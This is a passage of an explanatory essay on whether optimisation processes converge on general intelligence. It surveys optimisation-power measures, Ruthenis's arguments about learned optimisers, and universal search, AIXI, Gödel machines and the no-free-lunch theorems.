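# Does Optimisation Converge on General Intelligence?

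## What does it mean to say that optimisation ends in general intelligence?

Optimisation, in the broad sense common in theoretical work on intelligence, is any process that searches a space of possibilities and reliably finds ones that score well by some criterion. In natural selection, the possibilities are heritable variants of organisms, and the criterion is how well they reproduce. Gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning, starts from a neural network with more or less random weights. It repeatedly measures the network's error on some data and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Neither process involves foresight, but both produce things that random sampling would almost never produce.

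Some writers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they arise, argue that an optimisation process with limited resources and a wide enough range of problems will eventually arrive at general intelligence, meaning efficient problem solving across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones. If they are right, we should expect general intelligence wherever optimisation runs for long enough on varied enough problems, not only in the human lineage.

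The argument involves two levels. The outer optimiser is the process that does the selecting, such as evolution or a training algorithm, and the learned solver is the organism, network or program it produces. A learned solver may be a bundle of fixed responses, or it may itself search for good actions when it runs, which makes it a learned optimiser (a "mesa-optimiser" in the technical literature). *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, illustrates the contrast with plants and animals, in a passage quoted in Thane Ruthenis's *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (2022). Evolution tunes a plant's responses in advance and has to keep them simple because they must work in many situations, whereas an animal with a nervous system works out part of its behaviour on the spot.

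### Counting optimisation in bits

The usual way to quantify optimisation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, who set it out in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it some weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by the criterion in question. Then look at the outcome that the process actually reached, and count how many outcomes rank at least as high. If *n* out of *N* do, the optimisation power in bits is

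$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

A process that reaches an outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million, and each further bit halves the target. When outcomes are continuous, we compare volumes instead of counting outcomes.

Yudkowsky's example of an optimised object is a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange roughly 10²⁹ atoms, a vanishingly small fraction make a working vehicle, and fewer still make one as good as a Corolla. The car is therefore very highly optimised, though it is not optimal, because faster and safer cars are possible.

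The number of bits depends on what one takes as the unoptimised background. For this background, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, uses a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent what one would expect if the agent did nothing. The measure also needs a consistent ranking, which does not always exist in nature. Gene variant A can outcompete B, and B outcompete C, while C outcompetes A. Yudkowsky accepts that a system going through such a cycle is not optimising at all, so natural selection fits the definition only where fitness puts the variants in a stable order. He also grants that nobody can calculate the number exactly outside small, formal domains.

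A bigger gap is that counting bits ignores how much search it took to get them. One commenter on *Optimization* observed that if you ignore time, resources and the number of evaluations, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Even with random sampling, you can expect about 10 bits from the best of 1,024 outcomes and about 20 from the best of a million, since each additional bit requires twice as many samples.

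Yudkowsky proposed to measure intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By that measure he calls evolution stupid, even though human engineers cannot yet build a butterfly, because evolution needed a planet full of species and an enormous amount of time to produce one. "Dividing" is meant loosely here, since time, memory, energy and data have no common unit, and a solver can use little of one and a lot of another. Anyone making a claim about efficiency therefore has to say which resource is scarce.

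Efficiency alone is still not enough, since a chess program can be very efficient at chess and useless at everything else. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the definition most of the later debate adopts. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people bring about unlikely things, and that the definition did not yet distinguish intelligence from these. Yudkowsky replied that he did not mean to equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. The definition therefore relies on the words "efficient" and "cross-domain" to distinguish intelligence from wealth and power.

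The LessWrong wiki's entry *General intelligence* (2025) illustrates what it means to cross domains. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver is born with an instinct for dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The entry adds that general intelligence need not be human-level, since a mind could be weaker than ours overall and still learn a wide variety of things. It need not be perfect either. Suppose someone picks a long random string, runs it through a secure hash function (one that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse), and builds a tiny program that stores the string. That program can recover the string from its hash, but no general reasoner that fits inside the physical universe could work it out from the hash alone.

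Generality is therefore always relative to some set of problems. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, by the blogger DragonGod, adopts Yudkowsky's definition and requires optimisers to be universal only over domains that occur in the real world. It adds that "universal" must also imply "efficient", because random search eventually finds the right answer too. A more sceptical post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, suggests that the concept is too simple because it collapses many abilities into one quality, which may lead people to overestimate how likely such systems are. This report later covers rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, which disagree on these questions.

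### The argument in steps

No single text contains the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction, based mostly on *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* and its sequel, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* (2022), both by Ruthenis. It also draws on Yudkowsky's definitions. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) addresses a closely related question about trained networks.

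1. An outer optimiser works on many problems that call for different behaviour, and its solvers have limited memory, time, data and energy.
2. While the problems are few or simple, narrow methods win. A general method needs machinery of its own, which costs more than a handful of tailored tricks.
3. Each new kind of problem demands another tailored trick, whereas a general method can serve again. Meanwhile solvers become more efficient, and general methods that used to be too expensive come within budget.
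4. Past some point the general method is the cheaper way to reach the same score, and the outer optimiser keeps it.
5. The general method also works on unfamiliar problems, and one of these is the problem of finding better methods.
6. Further improvement becomes easier, so the process keeps moving towards generality.

In the second step, Ruthenis concedes that a powerful model trained on mathematics can just develop some heuristics for mathematics and stop there, "up to a certain level of domain complexity". For the third step, he imagines an agent trained on thousands of games with different rules. The agent could store a separate set of heuristics for each game, plus cues for when to use each set, but at some point this must strain its memory.

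A little algebra shows what the third and fourth steps need. Let a specialist cost *s* for each kind of problem. Let the general method cost *G* once, plus *g* to adapt it to each kind. With *k* kinds of problem the general method is cheaper when

$$G + kg < ks, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k > \frac{G}{s-g}$$

provided that *g* is smaller than *s*. If adapting the general method to a new problem costs as much as building a specialist, no amount of diversity will tip the balance. The role of efficiency is also less straightforward than the third step suggests. An advance that makes everything cheaper in the same proportion leaves the threshold exactly where it was. An advance tips the balance towards the general method only if that method was previously over budget, or if the advance cuts its total cost, *G* + *kg*, by a larger proportion than it cuts the specialists' total, *ks*. So efficiency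 opens the door to general methods, but it can just as well make the specialists better. Why diverse problems might still favour one general solver gets a fuller treatment further on.

The fifth and sixth steps go beyond the claim that a general solver appears, and claim that the process continues in that direction. Ordinary search algorithms show this kind of reuse. A route-finder that accepts any two points can plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by calling itself on the leg to Sacramento. Ruthenis needs something much stronger. In his story, a network starts as a set of fixed reactions and acquires a minor ability to adjust them. That ability grows into planning, which takes the system into situations where the old reactions no longer work, and this makes planning more valuable still. He labels the post "highly speculative" and warns that a detailed story about a process nobody has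 observed is bound to be wrong in its particulars.

### Point masses and square circles

When a reader of *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* asked what "optimizer" meant, Ruthenis answered that he had in mind a highly capable learner, one that could work out how almost any environment behaves and then do well there. He said its generality is also what makes it efficient, contrary to the possible objection that generality and efficiency conflict from the start.

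Ruthenis gives the example of a general model that receives an atom-by-atom description of the solar system and has to predict roughly how the Earth will move over the next year. The model could keep computing with atoms, or it could discard nearly all of that information, treat each large body as a point with a mass, and integrate the equations of motion numerically. The second method takes far less computation and loses very little accuracy. To use it, the model has to know how to translate between representations and how to keep track of "the Earth" when its representation changes from a collection of atoms to a point. Ruthenis adds that a model trained only for this task could learn just this one translation, so only a system that has not met the problem before needs the general ability.

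The reply was that a square circle is also square and circular by definition, which is no reason to believe that one exists. There has to be a trade-off, because once the model has discarded the information about atoms, it is no longer general.

The reply is right that the point-mass model is useless for predicting next week's weather. But Ruthenis attributed generality to the procedure that chose the model, and that procedure can choose a different simplification for the next question if it still has access to the detailed description. The example therefore supports a weaker claim, that general methods can produce efficient special-purpose models on demand. Working out which details to discard still takes time and memory, which an astronomer's purpose-built program saves by starting with the right simplification.

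The trade-off therefore remains, but as a matter of degree. A summary of *orthogonality is expensive*, a post by the blogger Beren, places full generality at one end of a curve, where reaching it would take prohibitive resources, and different architectures at various points along the curve. Beren traces the trade-off to the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems. On this view, an optimisation process that "ends in generality" ends somewhere on the curve, at a point that depends on the curve's shape.

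### When the claim is true by definition

In the same exchange, Ruthenis remarked that an optimiser in his sense is "general by definition". This risks making the whole thesis trivial. If "optimiser" already means something that performs well in effectively any environment, the claim that optimisers are general only restates the definition. Yudkowsky's definition carries the same risk, because on his usage a process that optimises efficiently across domains is already a general intelligence.

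The claim is informative only if the optimisation process does not already meet the definition of general intelligence, and the claim is about what that process produces or becomes. Natural selection, for example, is broad enough to have shaped eyes, immune systems and nest-building instincts, but it is too slow and wasteful to meet the definition. The concept of natural selection does not imply that it would produce an animal that can plan a space probe. Similarly, gradient descent can train a network that only reads handwritten digits or one that converses on thousands of subjects, and the definition of the algorithm does not determine which to expect.

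An optimisation process can produce something intelligent without becoming more intelligent itself, as evolution can when it produces an intelligent animal. For the process as a whole to become more general, it must change how it searches, or its products must take over some of the searching.

The thesis also becomes a truism if it means only that optimisation could find a general problem solver. Training a large network is a search through something like the space of all programs, and that space contains general problem solvers, so the search could find one. It could also find a program that prints the works of Shakespeare. The fact that the space contains a program is no evidence that a search will find it with any reasonable amount of compute.

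### Four claims that evidence can bear on

Apart from the truisms, the argument consists of four claims, each of which could be false even if some of the others are true.

The existence claim is that there are solvers that do well over a broad, stated range of problems, using no more time and computation than a real system could have. The claim needs both the breadth and the resource limit. Universal search, the subject of the next section, is formally guaranteed to solve very large classes of problems, but the guarantees allow it to take longer than any real system could run.

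The selection claim is that outer optimisers actually find such solvers. The third and fourth steps of the argument fall under this claim, and whether it holds is an empirical question in each case. Even if a general solver exists and needs fewer resources than all the specialists together, an optimiser that makes small improvements without foresight may never reach it.

The claim can also be about competitive advantage, meaning that general solvers beat specialists when the two compete for the same work or resources. This is different from selection. A training run may settle on a generalist because its designers asked for one network to do everything, and buyers may still prefer a dozen cheaper narrow tools. Confident predictions here deserve caution, since some people seriously predicted that superhuman play at Go would require general AI and, according to the wiki entry, it did not.

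The feedback claim is that generality makes further optimisation easier, including optimisation towards more generality. It is the most ambitious of the four claims and has the least support in the posts, since the main mechanism proposed is Ruthenis's account of planning. The other three could all be true even if this one is false. We would then expect general solvers to appear and do well, but each further gain to be at least as hard to achieve as the last.

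### Where the process stops, and which processes

Optimisation ends in general intelligence if general intelligence is a convergent endpoint, meaning a result that many different optimisation processes reach from different starting points and then keep. This is a stronger claim than saying that optimisation passes through general intelligence, because a process could reach generality and then lose it. A general learner might enter a new environment, work out the rules, and find that they never change. A fixed routine would then do the same job with less memory and energy, and an outer optimiser under pressure to save both would tend to replace the learner with the routine. In that case, generality would be a stage on the way to specialisation. For it to be an endpoint, new problems must keep arriving, or something else must keep the general solver in place. The feedback claim is meant to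 explain why generality would last.

How plausible an endpoint looks depends partly on whether generality comes in degrees. Ruthenis's later post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), describes a view on which a system either is a general intelligence or is not, and its capabilities rise sharply once it becomes one. If so, optimisation has a definite point it could reach. Beren's trade-off curve has no such threshold, and a process could move back down the curve as easily as it moved up.

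The other ambiguity is which optimisers the claim covers. If it covers all of them, it is false. Perfect play at noughts and crosses fits in a small table, so an optimiser that works only on that game gains nothing from being more general, however long it runs. The same ambiguity came up when Ruthenis wrote that "any sufficiently powerful calculator desperately wants to be an optimizer". A reader asked why a system that only did arithmetic should turn into an optimiser. Ruthenis replied that the phrase was poetic and that he meant theorem-provers, which may have to invent whole new fields of mathematics to solve hard problems.

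So the defensible version of the claim is about optimisers that face diverse problems, or a single domain rich enough to contain many different ones. It needs a measure of diversity that doesn't depend on the outcome. If a set of problems counts as diverse enough only after a general solver has appeared, the claim is impossible to refute and becomes trivial again. Testing it means first fixing the set of problems, by their number and by how much their solutions differ, and then looking at what the optimiser produces.

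## Can one procedure solve every well-defined problem, and at what cost?

Some procedures can solve every problem in a very large class. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published the oldest in 1973, and it takes only a few lines to describe. It works on any problem whose answers are quick to check, however hard they are to find. Factoring a large number is one example, because anyone can check two candidate factors by multiplying them.

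### Levin's universal search

Levin's method searches through programs rather than through answers:

1. Take all the programs a computer could run, as strings of 0s and 1s.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give a program of length *l* bits a share of about $2^{-l}$ of the computing time.
3. Whenever a program outputs something, check whether it solves the problem.
4. Stop as soon as an answer passes the check.

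A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The method uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole. Most of the programs are useless, but those that output wrong answers fail the check, and those that never finish use only their own share of the time.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the cost. If some program *p* of length *l* solves the problem, the search takes at most

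$$2^{l} \times (\text{running time of } p + \text{time to check its answer})$$

Ignoring constants and the time spent checking solutions, the search finds a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps after about a billion steps, because it gives that program only one step in a million. Each additional bit doubles the number of search steps. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen characters of text, and if it also needs 1,000 steps, the bound is about 10³³ steps. A computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about forty million years to run that many.

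Computer scientists still call the method optimal because the factor $2^{l}$ depends on the program and not on the size of the input. If the best program takes *n*³ steps on an input of length *n*, and checking takes no longer, then Levin search takes at most a fixed multiple of *n*³. Levin recognised that a fixed multiple can be too large to be practical, and Schmidhuber quotes him in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* as saying that "only math nerds" would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite.

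The multiple is small when there are few options. Schmidhuber describes a designer who cannot decide between two standard ways of exploring a tree of possibilities. Running both in parallel at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone. Levin search applies the same method to all programs, so the multiple is larger.

A cruder variant of universal search gives every second step to the first program on a list, every second remaining step to the next program, and so on. A program's share halves with each place on the list, so it shrinks much faster than in the better-organised search, where it halves with each extra bit of length. Hutter points out that the better-organised search is itself a program on this list, so the crude search runs it too and is slower by only a constant factor. The same is true of any better search method someone might invent, though the constant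 may be enormous.

### The fastest algorithm for everything, plus a constant

Levin search is of little use where checking an answer takes about as long as computing it. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two matrices (square tables of numbers). His own algorithm replaces the check with a mathematical proof. It starts from a formal specification of the problem and runs three processes side by side:

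- One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible formal proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that some program meets the specification within some time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list.
- Another 10% goes to calculating these time bounds for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running whichever listed program currently has the lowest bound.

Let *p* be any program that provably solves the problem, with a running time on input *x* that is provably no more than $t_p(x)$. Hutter's theorem states that his algorithm *M* finishes within

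$$\text{time}_M(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound, which is often negligible, and the constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on *p* but not on *x*. Nobody has to know *p* or the proofs in advance. If a method for multiplying *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*² log *n* steps exists, with a proof, Hutter's algorithm would multiply large enough matrices within about five times that method's running time, even if no mathematician ever discovered the method.

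The catch is in the last term. For a proof of length *L* bits, Hutter's estimate is

$$c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot O(L^2)$$

because the search may have to go through every shorter proof first. A proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, already puts the estimate above 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous", and hopes that cleverer theorem-proving would shrink them. He also notes that the proof search does not depend on the input, so a machine that keeps solving the same kind of problem pays $c_p$ only once. Schmidhuber is less patient with constants. The last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, he remarks, but this will not comfort him.

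The drawback of this kind of universality is running time, since *M* adds only a fixed number of instructions to the specification. Hutter proves that one program is both among the shortest that provably compute a given function and runs within the time bound in his theorem. The restriction to provable programs is essential because, for some problems, every algorithm has a faster one.

The theorem also doesn't help with badly specified problems. Hutter (2003) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, where even stating the problem is hard. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn how that environment works, which the theory treats first as a prediction problem.

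### Predicting a sequence from an unknown source

Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964. It rests on the idea that simpler explanations deserve more weight, and the usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here *U* is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Switching to another universal machine changes *K* by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. No algorithm can calculate *K* in general. Finding a short program for *x* shows that *K* is at most that program's length, but a shorter program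 may exist.

Solomonoff induction gives every program of length *l* the weight $2^{-l}$. After each observed symbol, it discards the programs whose output disagrees with the data and predicts the next symbol from the weights of those that remain. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates the result that Solomonoff induction makes at most about *K*(*x*) errors on a binary sequence *x* that some program generates, where *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest such program.

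If the method always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the shortest correct program keeps its weight of $2^{-K(x)}$ throughout, so the remaining weight can halve at most *K*(*x*) times. If the shortest correct program has 1,000 bits, the method makes at most 1,000 errors, even if the sequence never ends.

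This is a very efficient use of data, but it requires infinite computation. The method depends on determining which of infinitely many programs will eventually output another symbol, and no algorithm can do that for all of them.

### Legg's limit on computable predictors

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that, in one sense, a predictor that runs on a real computer cannot be both simple and nearly as general. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that generates a sequence by running the predictor on the sequence so far and adding the opposite of its prediction at each step. The predictor is wrong every time, yet the program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor.

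Every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n* or more. Legg counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data. Such predictors exist with complexity only slightly above *n*. But beyond some value of *n*, which Legg estimates to be on the order of 1,000, it is impossible to prove that a particular program is one of them. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Evolution and gradient descent do not rely on proofs, so this limit does not obstruct them.

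Another result in the same paper considerably weakens the theorem's apparent case against a compact general intelligence. The sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose first *n* symbols some program can produce in fewer than $2^n$ steps once *n* is large enough. That surely covers anything a real learner will meet. Running time is again the problem, because this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, so after 50 symbols a single prediction takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps.

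Legg's argument still holds if the measure of complexity counts running time as well as length, because flipping a prediction takes almost no computation. For any predictor fast enough to use, there is a sequence that it fails to predict and that takes about as much computation to generate as the predictor takes to run. Whether such sequences occur outside mathematics is a separate question.

### AIXI and its time-bounded version

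AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle *k* the agent chooses an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle *m*, and the action is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-l(q)}$$

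The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Every program *q* is a possible environment, and the last sum adds up the weights of the programs that would output a given series of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. AIXI multiplies this sum by the total future reward. The alternating sums and maxima then average over the environment's possible responses and pick the best action at each of the agent's turns. As the history grows, programs that contradict it drop out of the sum.

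Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure, which averages reward over all computable environments. But it may not be the best agent in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth would do better here, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

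AIXI is uncomputable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm. A computer could produce better and better approximations of the right action, but it could not in general determine when it had reached that action.

Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXI*tl*, is computable. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that use at most *t* steps per cycle. Before acting, it searches all proofs up to length *L* for programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle it runs all of these programs, up to $2^l$ of them, and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest reward estimate. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the set-up time as on the order of $L \cdot 2^L$ and the time per cycle as on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$.

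Hutter claims that AIXI*tl* is effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the limits *t* and *l*. But AIXI*tl* does not keep to those limits. If *l* is 100 bits, it can take about 10³⁰ times as long per cycle as the agents it beats, so the result does not show that it would beat an agent with the same computing power.

### How much AIXI depends on the choice of machine

All these weights depend on program length, which depends on the choice of universal machine. That choice hardly matters for prediction, because switching machines adds only a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

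Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. One can choose a universal machine that gives this trap a very large weight. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap and the normal environment produce the same observations, so the agent gets no evidence against the trap.

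Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the construction uses a threshold of 0.01. AIXI then gives the trap a probability of about 99%, so departing from the policy has an expected value below 0.01. AIXI will follow the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above 0.01. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets one in three right, AIXI does worse than someone tossing a coin. This happens because AIXI plans ahead. An agent that maximises only the next reward would still learn to predict the bits, because the risk of a later trap wouldn't affect its choice.

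On the Legg-Hutter measure, AIXI built on a bad machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. Pareto optimality doesn't help to distinguish between policies, because every policy has it. If a rival policy does better in one environment, there is another computable environment that rewards the original policy and punishes the rival when their actions first differ.

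Leike and Hutter agree that these contrived machines should be regarded as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. They consider requiring that the machine and a standard reference machine can imitate each other using short translators, but the reference machine must still be chosen. In the dogmatic case, translating from the standard machine to the bad one takes only 7 extra bits for a threshold of 0.01.

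More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that were the true one. But Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that explores enough to approach optimal behaviour on average in every computable environment, and it has to take actions that it knows are very probably harmful or dangerous.

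So even with unlimited computation, a learner still needs a good inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others. The next section covers the no-free-lunch theorems, which are related results about averages over all problems.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin search starts from scratch on every problem, whereas Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) can reuse earlier solutions. It receives problems in a fixed order and permanently stores each program that works. On the next problem, it spends half its time testing programs that extend the most recent successful program and half testing fresh programs, which can call stored code or copy and edit it. If the goal is one program for the whole series, a fresh program also has to solve all the earlier problems.

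Reusing stored code shortens the search because search time grows exponentially with the length of the new part of the program. Suppose again that the solution has 20 bits and runs for 1,000 steps. If stored code supplies all but 8 of those bits, the search takes about 256,000 steps instead of a billion. OOPS can take up to 8 times as long because it divides its time, repeatedly doubles its time limit, and undoes the effects of failed programs, but the total is still at most about two million steps.

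Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes $2^n - 1$ moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program (one that calls itself) can solve it for any *n*. On a personal computer, OOPS could not solve it for more than three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task that also has a recursive solution, printing *n* ones followed by *n* twos. It found a general program for that task in about 0.3 days, and a general Hanoi solver within another two to three days.

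The Hanoi program began with three instructions that raised the probability of the instructions in the earlier, stored program, rather than calling that program. Those stored instructions happened to be useful for writing recursive code. Schmidhuber estimates that raising their probability sped up the search about a thousandfold. He puts the solution's probability at 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ with the earlier program and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ without it, a difference of about 11 bits.

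This is a real case of experience on one problem improving the search for solutions to another, but it is a single demonstration and involved a great deal of human help. Schmidhuber chose the preparatory task, supplied instructions for moving disks, and raised the probabilities of the instructions he expected to matter. He notes that the search would have found the ten-disk solution within an hour, without any preparatory task, if the language had contained only the seven instructions needed for the Hanoi part, though such a language would no longer be universal.

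OOPS also depends on the order of the problems and how closely they are related. It does not generate easier subtasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer than tackling the final problem directly. Useful pieces also become harder to find as the store of old programs grows. Most pairs of strings share no information, so reuse helps only because the problems people care about are unusually similar.

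Even then, the new part has to be short. Schmidhuber estimates that an OOPS computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limits of computation, might take up to a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps, but would fail for centuries to find an additional 300-bit program.

### A program that rewrites itself when it has a proof

OOPS can change the probabilities it searches with, but its basic division of time stays fixed. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change every part of its software. Its initial program contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher running alongside it. It also contains axioms describing the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that defines success and takes computing time into account.

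The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself. Leaving the code as it is would include continuing to search for better rewrites, so the proof shows that making this rewrite now has higher expected utility than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal in this sense. Because the utility function counts actual steps, the machine can also try to reduce the huge constants that Levin's and Hutter's methods leave in place.

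The guarantee depends on the axioms and on what the machine can prove in time. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Its initial proof searcher is a version of Levin search, so the time needed to find the first useful proof can grow exponentially with the length of the program that generates it. The theory doesn't predict how often useful rewrites will turn up, or whether each one makes the next easier to find.

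Self-improvement need not make a machine more general either. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action for ever, as quickly as possible. There it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and become a fixed routine. This is the same return to specialisation described in the previous section, except that the machine makes the change itself.

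### From existence to selection

The existence claim in the previous section requires a solver that is both broad and practical to run. Universal search is more than broad enough, but in general it needs too much computation. In the break-even formula *G* + *kg* < *ks*, the one-off effort *G* of the general method is small, since Levin's procedure fits on a page. The effort *g* of adapting it to each new kind of problem is enormous, because it is the whole search. If an outer optimiser has to find each specialist by an equally blind search, then *s* is as large as *g* and the general method never breaks even.

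Reuse can bring *g* below *s* only if the solutions share parts. This makes the condition about diverse problems more precise. The problems must differ enough that solving them separately takes a lot of resources, but be related enough that work on one shortens the search for the next. A thousand unrelated problems would be very diverse, but OOPS would have nothing to reuse.

These theorems do not show whether evolution or gradient descent would find such a method. People designed every procedure in this section, whereas those optimisers make small improvements without foresight, and they are unlikely to find Levin search that way. With a budget of a million steps, Levin search would run the 20-bit program in the earlier example for about one of the 1,000 steps it needs, and so would score nothing on that problem, whereas a crude trick that works on a few cases would score at once. An outer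 optimiser can reach a general solver only through intermediate forms that are already useful on the problems it faces, and the theory of universal search does not supply them.

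## Is any intelligence truly general?

Levin search can solve every problem in a very large class if it has enough time. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to suggest that no method can be this general. They imply that, on average over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other, including picking at random. People who doubt that general intelligence is possible often cite these theorems, so it matters what the average covers.

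### Why every search order ties on average

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers a finite set of points and an unknown function *f* that gives each point one of finitely many values. A search algorithm chooses a point, evaluates *f* there, and uses all the results so far to choose the next point. Only evaluations of new points count. Performance depends on the values found, not on how long the algorithm takes to choose points.

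Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the formal statement. For any two search algorithms *A* and *B*, and any number *m* of looks,

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid f, m, A] = \sum_f \mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid f, m, B]$$

Here Φ is any performance measure calculated from the *m* values. The sum weights every possible function equally, which is the averaging assumption.

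A small example shows why this holds. Three points *a*, *b* and *c* each have the value 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. The goal is to find a 1. The table shows how many points each of three search orders must check for each function.

| Values at *a*, *b*, *c* | Order *a, b, c* | Order *c, b, a* | Order *c, a, b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
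| 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Every order needs a total of 11 looks to find a 1 in each of the seven functions that contain one, an average of about 1.57. Half of the eight functions have a 1 at whichever point the searcher tries first. If that point turns out to be 0, four functions remain, and half of those have a 1 at whichever point it tries next. The values the searcher has seen give it no information about the others, so no rule for choosing the next point can help.

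By the same reasoning, a method that always climbs towards higher values finds the highest point no faster, on average, than one that always descends. Wolpert applies the corresponding theorem for learning to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learning methods on held-out data and choosing the one that does best. Choosing the one that does worst would work equally well on unseen cases, averaged over all possible learning problems. He uses this result to argue that the usual practice relies on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

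### Real problems are not a random sample

If the values never fall from *a* to *c*, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. Whenever there is a 1, looking at *c* first finds one immediately, whereas the order *a, b, c* takes two looks on average. The two searches no longer tie because the set contains 001 but not 010, which has the same values in a different order.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint consider a finite set of equally likely functions. All algorithms perform equally well on average over this set if and only if every shuffling of a function's values among the points gives another function in the set. They add that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For example, a photograph assigns a brightness to each position, and shuffling the positions turns it into noise rather than another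 photograph.

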